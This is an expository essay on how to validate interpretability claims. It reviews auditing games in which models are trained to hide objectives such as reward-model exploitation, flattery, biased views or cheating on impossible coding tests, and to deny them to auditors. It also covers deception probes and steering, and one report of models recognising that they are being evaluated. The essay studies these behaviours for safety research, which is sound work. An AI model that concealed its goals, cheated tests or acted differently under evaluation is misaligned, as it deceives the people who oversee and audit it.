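Audits apply the same idea to large language models. The designers plant a behaviour instead of a circuit, and the auditors have to identify it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, which are networks that score a model's answers during training. One of the errors was a preference for non-standard names in Python code. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later reproduced the model, and their paper, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), explains that it also learned to conceal that it was exploiting these errors.

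Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three of them had the model's weights and samples of its training data. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective, so at least two of the successful teams must have had training data. The game shows that people can uncover a hidden objective, but a team that can search the training data may not need to interpret the network.

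Human teams can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so researchers have turned to automated auditors. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations with a model in parallel. The agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

AuditBench is a larger test, with 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, or giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in some models by training them on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and in others by training them on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had shown the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker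 or a stronger method.

The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a further model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and set of tools. These are some of the results:

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
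| Having the model continue plain text, from many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, from many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answers, from many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Records of earlier automated conversations | 30.9% |
| Shifting the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not require access to the model's activations. They did well when a separate model generated the prompts, but when the auditor wrote its own prompts, it did no better with these tools than without them. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the auditor never used it.

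Tools that read or change activations raised the auditor's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered it by almost 4 percentage points. In one of the easiest models, which was biased against AI regulation, the auditor found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts without extra tools, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 of 16 with plain-text continuation.

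A tool can also produce useful evidence that the auditor fails to interpret. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder found a feature for the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor then asked general questions about puzzles and coding. These results therefore measure how well Haiku 4.5 uses each tool, and a more capable auditor might learn more from the same evidence.

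The scoring is also generous, because only one of the ten guesses has to be right. Flattery and excessive deference to users are well-known faults in language models, so an auditor might name them without any evidence. A useful baseline would be how often the ten guesses include the planted behaviour when the auditor has seen only an unmodified Llama model.

### How planted structure differs from natural structure

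Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find. In the AuditBench models that had learned from documents, having the models continue plain text revealed the behaviour in over 80% of attempts, probably because the task resembled their training. When the model that favoured Anthropic researchers was made to write a user's message, it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. Both methods exposed traces of the planting, and a behaviour that arose gradually from a huge and varied training set might not leave such distinctive traces. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this, and cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes only a small, interpretable part of a model's representations.

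But planted behaviours can also be unusually hard to find, because designers can train a model to hide them. The AuditBench models trained on demonstrations and given the stronger training against confession were the hardest to audit, with an average success rate of 22.2% across tools, compared with 51.3% for the easiest group. By contrast, many users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, and nobody is known to have trained it to deny flattering people.

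The difference matters if we want to estimate how much an audit has missed. Software testers sometimes add known errors to a program and use the share they find to estimate how many real errors remain. Suppose an auditor finds ten unplanted problems in a set of models. If the auditor finds such problems at the same rate as in the easiest AuditBench models, there are about 20 in total. At the rate for the hardest models, there are about 45. We don't know which rate is closer to the rate for unplanted problems, or whether either is close.

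Recovering a planted structure is also a different task from discovering an unplanted one. The auditor in a planted test knows that there is something to find, and the designers have already described it in words. An analyst of an ordinary network has neither advantage. Someone who looked for carrying in the modular addition network, for example, would have missed the Fourier strategy, which no one had expected. A planted test may also give an auditor no credit for finding a real problem, such as one of Llama's existing quirks, which Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove.

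Anthropic reports that its agent also found unplanted behaviours described in the company's published assessment of Claude 4, including a tendency for some conversations to drift into "spiritual bliss". Anyone can confirm a behaviour like this by talking to the model, but claims about internal structure are harder to check.

The GPT-4o model that became broadly misaligned after training on insecure code is an intermediate case. Researchers chose its training examples and could compare it with the original model, but they did not design the broader misalignment. The OpenAI researchers who found the "toxic persona" direction in a similar model therefore had no known design to check their interpretation against, and had to test it with interventions.

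## What a sound interpretation would have to show

Most networks have no known design to check an interpretation against, so researchers have to support it with other evidence. Five requirements guard against the most common mistakes, though a modest claim may need to meet only some of them. For example, researchers can show that a network uses a category without showing where the category came from.

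### Five requirements

An interpretation that claims a network learned some structure should explain more than the encoding and the training data do by themselves. To test this, analysts can look for the same structure without the network, by sorting the target codes or counting words. NETtalk's separation of vowels from consonants fails this test because the target codes already separated them.

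The same analysis should also give a clearly worse result on random networks. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier, have failed this test. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) cites a 2020 paper in which the maps barely changed when researchers randomised some of a model's layers. A convincing outline of a bird could therefore come from the picture itself, regardless of what the model had learned.

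An interpretation should predict what happens when researchers change the network or give it new inputs. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B handles conflicting instructions, such as one to answer in JSON and another to answer in plain text. The direction in activation space that best separated the cases worked poorly for changing the outcome. Adding it to the activations scored 0.156, while the average of four probes scored up to 0.530. Another setting scored 0.276 on an automatic check, although 98.3% of its answers were repetition loops.

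Hendrycks and Hiscott describe an interpretation that failed on new inputs. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of neurons that seemed to perform a task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. When the task's format changed slightly, the same neurons accounted for less of the model's performance.

Predictions are more convincing if researchers decide in advance what would count as success. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues for numerical pass marks, because a researcher who misses one can't quietly replace the claim with a weaker one. It reports that its own pass marks exposed a problem in attribution patching, a fast way to estimate the effects of patches. Near the end of training, the estimates were negatively correlated with the measured effects.

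An interpretation should account for most of the computation it claims to explain. One measure that Barez and colleagues list is how much of the network's loss the explanation recovers, which we can calculate as

share recovered = (loss with everything removed − loss with only the explained parts) / (loss with everything removed − loss of the full network)

If these losses are 6.0, 2.8 and 2.0, the share is 3.2/4.0, or 80%. An interpretation with a high share can still leave out something important. For example, an account of the variable-tracing transformer could predict nearly every answer and still miss its shortcut.

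Analysts should state which rival accounts their interpretation excludes and what evidence excludes them. For example, an analyst who tested only the Clock algorithm on a modular addition network could miss that the Pizza algorithm fits the network better.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) judged four common families of interpretation methods by whether the claims they produce can be refuted, reproduced and used for prediction. None clearly met all three standards. Probing came closest, with a "yes" for reproducibility and a "maybe" for the other two. Reading attention patterns failed all three.

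### An example: "this direction represents deception"

Suppose researchers record a model's activations while it gives honest and deceptive answers. They subtract the honest average from the deceptive average to get a direction, **v**. Activations from new deceptive answers usually fall further along **v** than those from new honest ones, so the researchers claim that **v** represents deception.

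The claim depends on whether the researchers labelled the answers correctly. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) is mainly about strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A bluffing poker player does this, but a stick insect doesn't, and a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably doesn't either.

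In many test cases, it is unclear whether the model is lying. In one, the model plays a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that the documents were secure, but it also narrated the agent's posture and racing adrenaline, as if it were writing fiction. In another test, Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini was so hard to convince otherwise that they thought the prompt had changed its beliefs, in which case its false answers were honest.

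If the labels are sound, the researchers can test whether **v** merely reflects the words in the text. Prompts that invite deception often mention secrets or penalties, so a classifier given only the text might do equally well. Pairs of prompts that differ in a single fact would help, because the same answer could be true in one and a lie in the other. The researchers should also repeat the procedure, including the choice of layer, on copies of the model with random weights.

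Interventions are a harder test. In *Rift* (2026), a direction ranked deceptive answers above honest ones about 93% of the time. But adding it to the activations of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, did not produce coherent lies, and subtracting it from deceptive runs did not restore the truth in any of eight cases. The direction carries information about deception, but there is no evidence that it causes deception. Eight cases in one small model are too few to rule out an effect in other models.

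If steering reduces lying, it may do so by damaging the model. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) measured this damage with perplexity, which is roughly the number of next tokens a model is choosing between. Suppressing one deception direction gave a perplexity of 8 on ordinary text at the weakest setting and 276 at the strongest. Random directions left perplexity near normal, so they are not a sufficient control. A better control would be an unrelated direction that did as much damage.

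*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a clearer result for a direction that tracks whether answers are correct. Moving Qwen2-7B from one end of the direction to the other had an effect of 9.1 percentage points, compared with −0.8 for a random direction. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found no such control over correctness in the models it studied. Pushing the models either way along the correctness direction had similar effects, but if the direction represented correctness, pushing the opposite way should have the opposite effect.

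The same paper shows how a successful intervention can support a narrower claim than it seems to. One direction reliably controlled whether a model refused to answer, but it did so by selecting the first token. Forcing the model to start with the same words had the same effect without changing its activations. Similarly, adding **v** might only make a model begin with "No", after which it continues the lie.

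The researchers also need to test **v** on kinds of deception they did not use to find it. *The Point of No Return* (2026) uses situations with a measurable outcome, such as one where a guide can send an explorer the wrong way through a maze. It samples many continuations with and without steering and compares how often the model deceives. A good result in one setting may not carry over to another. In a pilot described in *Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved*, the performance of a probe on Gemma-2-2B fell to chance on unfamiliar data, while predictions based on the model's behaviour remained good.

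The researchers could test how much of the model's deception **v** accounts for by removing it and seeing which kinds of deception stop. The different kinds may have no common mechanism. Smith and colleagues compare this to a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program might find each one by searching ahead, without any internal feature for discovered attacks. If many lies leave **v** inactive, the researchers should claim only that it represents some deception.

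Excluding rival accounts requires situations in which they disagree:

| Situation | Deception | Statements the model believes are false | Any false statement | Fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model plays an honest character in a story | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive | Active |
| A user asks for a wrong answer and gets one | Inactive | Active | Active | Inactive |
| The model misleads a user with carefully chosen true statements | Active | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |
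| The model repeats an error it learned in training | Inactive | Inactive | Active | Inactive |

Each column shows how **v** should behave if it represents the property at the top. The third situation is especially useful because only the deception account predicts **v** to be active there. But it is hard to create, since the researchers must first establish that the model intends to mislead.

### Whether an uninterpreted network is a theory

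Psychologists faced a version of this problem when they began to use networks as models of the mind. In 1991 Michael McCloskey argued in *Networks and Theories* that connectionist networks are neither theories nor simulations of theories, although they may help researchers develop theories. Even if a network reads aloud as people do and makes the same mistakes, how it does so might be as hard to understand as how people do.

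Green argued in *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?* that every unobserved entity in a good theory has a specific job. Mendel could not see genes, but each gene he proposed accounted for a trait. A symbolic model of grammar may need a rule for attaching nouns because its sentences would be ungrammatical without it. But a neural network would probably work just as well without any given unit.

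Green imagines a historian who trains a network with 72 hidden units to predict whether political unrest will lead to revolution. The historian calls the hidden units "a distributed representation of the socio-political situation". The predictions are excellent, but the historian has learned very little about revolutions. Green suspected that having so many adjustable parts was part of the reason networks succeeded where symbolic models failed.

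One reply is that the theory may lie in the architecture, the training data and the learning rule, not in the individual units. Green considers this too vague to be of much scientific value, but such claims can be precise enough to be proved wrong. For example, researchers can claim that word order alone is enough for a network to learn grammatical categories, and then test the claim by training one.

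Green also accepts that a simulation can increase our knowledge if someone interprets its internal activity. Analysts have since done this for some small networks, such as the one that learned modular addition. His objection therefore applies only to networks that nobody has interpreted.

The objection changes when the network itself is what we want to explain. Nobody has to justify including unit 123 in a theory of Claude, because the unit is part of Claude. But an analyst who says only that Claude has "a distributed representation of deception" has explained as little as the historian.

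### Reading beliefs and goals from a network

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* by Chalmers argues that interpretations should identify a system's propositional attitudes as well as its concepts. These attitudes are states such as believing or wanting something to be the case. The concepts "kill" and "humans" could be active whether a system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". It also matters whether a system believes that a war has started or has the goal of starting one.

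His long-term aim is "thought logging", a continuous record of a system's most important attitudes. The log of a chess program might show the goal of winning, 80% confidence that a particular queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

As evidence for what a state represents, Chalmers considers the information it carries about the world and how the system uses it. Most theories of mental content rely on one or both. Probes mainly measure information, while patching mainly measures use. Current methods are much better at finding beliefs than goals, and even the beliefs can be fragile. After researchers edited a model to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower".

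Some philosophers argue that AI systems can't have beliefs because these systems lack minds or consciousness. Chalmers avoids this dispute by defining generalised attitudes that don't require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat represents the current temperature and has a target temperature as its goal.

The conference abstract *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) raises a different problem. Incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may fit all the evidence about an agent equally well, so there may be no unique series of thoughts to log. For example, a model might give a wrong answer because it wants to mislead the user or because it believes the answer is right.

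This objection is strongest when the evidence is only a few conversations. Researchers can also change a model's internal states and see which account predicts the result. Some uncertainty is harmless. In an example from Smith and colleagues, someone who has left a keycard at home may have no definite belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket, but we can still predict that they won't look for it at the office.

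In March 2026, The Decoder's *Philosopher David Chalmers* concluded that no existing method could provide a thought log. Two months later, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a method for turning Claude's activations into readable text. The commentary *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that, on 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark, this text indicated that the model had recognised it was being evaluated. It also warns that the text can contain false claims and depends on which layer researchers examine, so each entry in such a log would still be an interpretation that needs testing.

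### The case against a mechanistic approach

Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that researchers can explain large models by their parts. In a May 2025 AI Frontiers essay, they compare such models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing every molecule. A large model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind may be only a paragraph long. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, they argue, a much simpler model should be able to do the same work.

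The argument is persuasive against explaining a whole language model in a paragraph, but researchers can explain one behaviour at a time. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, agree that studying parts in isolation is not enough and recommend the coordinated strategies that life scientists use to work out how organisms function. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. The modular addition network contained one, but addition follows a simple rule, and much of what language models do may not.

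Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that a short explanation must leave out rare cases, where the risks often lie. This objection is harder to answer, because an explanation that predicts 99% of a model's answers may be useless for safety if the other 1% includes all the dangerous ones.

Their third argument is that more than a decade of work has produced almost no lasting benefit. They recommend representation engineering, which starts from patterns across many neurons and tries to strengthen or suppress traits such as honesty. They argue that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, so the overall organisation must matter more than individual components.

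This approach may well be more practical, but it needs the same evidence. The direction in *Rift* was a pattern across many neurons, and it still failed to control deception. Representation engineering can show that a change makes a model more honest in tests without showing why, so it does not solve the problem of rare cases either.

### Partial interpretations tested on tasks

Some supporters of mechanistic interpretability have also lowered their expectations. In September 2025, Robert Wiblin of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours reported that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead. DeepMind had already made sparse autoencoders a lower priority after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

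Nanda's team set out its new approach late that year in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Researchers choose a measurable task connected to a safety problem, start with the simplest methods, such as prompting or probing, and develop more complicated ones only if those fail. In a talk titled *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet's awareness of being evaluated, in which simple steering worked better than complex methods.

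One comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that people can rarely foresee the uses of a major discovery, and gave Newton and Darwin as examples. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that when understanding and task performance conflict, researchers favor performance, so they keep methods that beat a baseline whether or not those methods explain anything. DeepMind's approach partly allows for this, since it includes time-limited exploratory projects that end with a task to check the findings.

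Task performance is good evidence that a method is useful, but weaker evidence that its labels are right. A direction labelled "honesty" could reduce false statements by making a model more cautious. That may be enough for someone who wants fewer false statements, but the direction might fail when honesty requires the model to be bold.

### Networks trained to be easier to read

Another option is to change the network instead of the method of analysis. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

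They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they removed as many components as possible while keeping the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary "dense" models that were equally good at predicting code.

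The circuit for quotation marks has just 12 nodes, such as neurons and channels, and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark. Other tests showed that circuits like this were sufficient and necessary. The models still did the tasks when the researchers replaced every other node's activation with its average, and did much worse when they removed only the circuit.

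The best evidence comes from a circuit that determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages those detections over all the tokens so far. With invented numbers, a simple list with one opening bracket in 10 tokens gives 0.10, and a nested list with two gives 0.20. But a nested list with two opening brackets in 40 tokens gives only 0.05, so the model should close it with only one bracket. Gao and colleagues found that the complete model made this error on long lists. They also made it close a simple list with two brackets by putting unmatched brackets in an earlier comment.

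The explanation therefore predicted errors on new inputs, but it is less complete than it looks. The bracket circuit uses six channels with 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the simplified description leaves out another 59 components. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that replacing activations with averages is an imperfect test.

The models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models with similar abilities. For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes it easier to interpret but less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect the method to produce competitive frontier models.

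Later work has made the explanations more detailed. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers could be explained individually, far more than in Pythia-70m, a dense model used for comparison.

These neat circuits are partly designed, because the training method forced the networks to use few connections, so they are weak evidence that dense models contain similar circuits. Dense models with similar abilities also made the long-list error, which suggests that they may average brackets too, although they could fail on long lists for other reasons.

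Gao and colleagues tested the connection more directly by training a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of a dense model. They changed the sparse model's representation of a quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the dense model's activations. This made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar experiment on when to end a line of code with a colon had a weaker effect.
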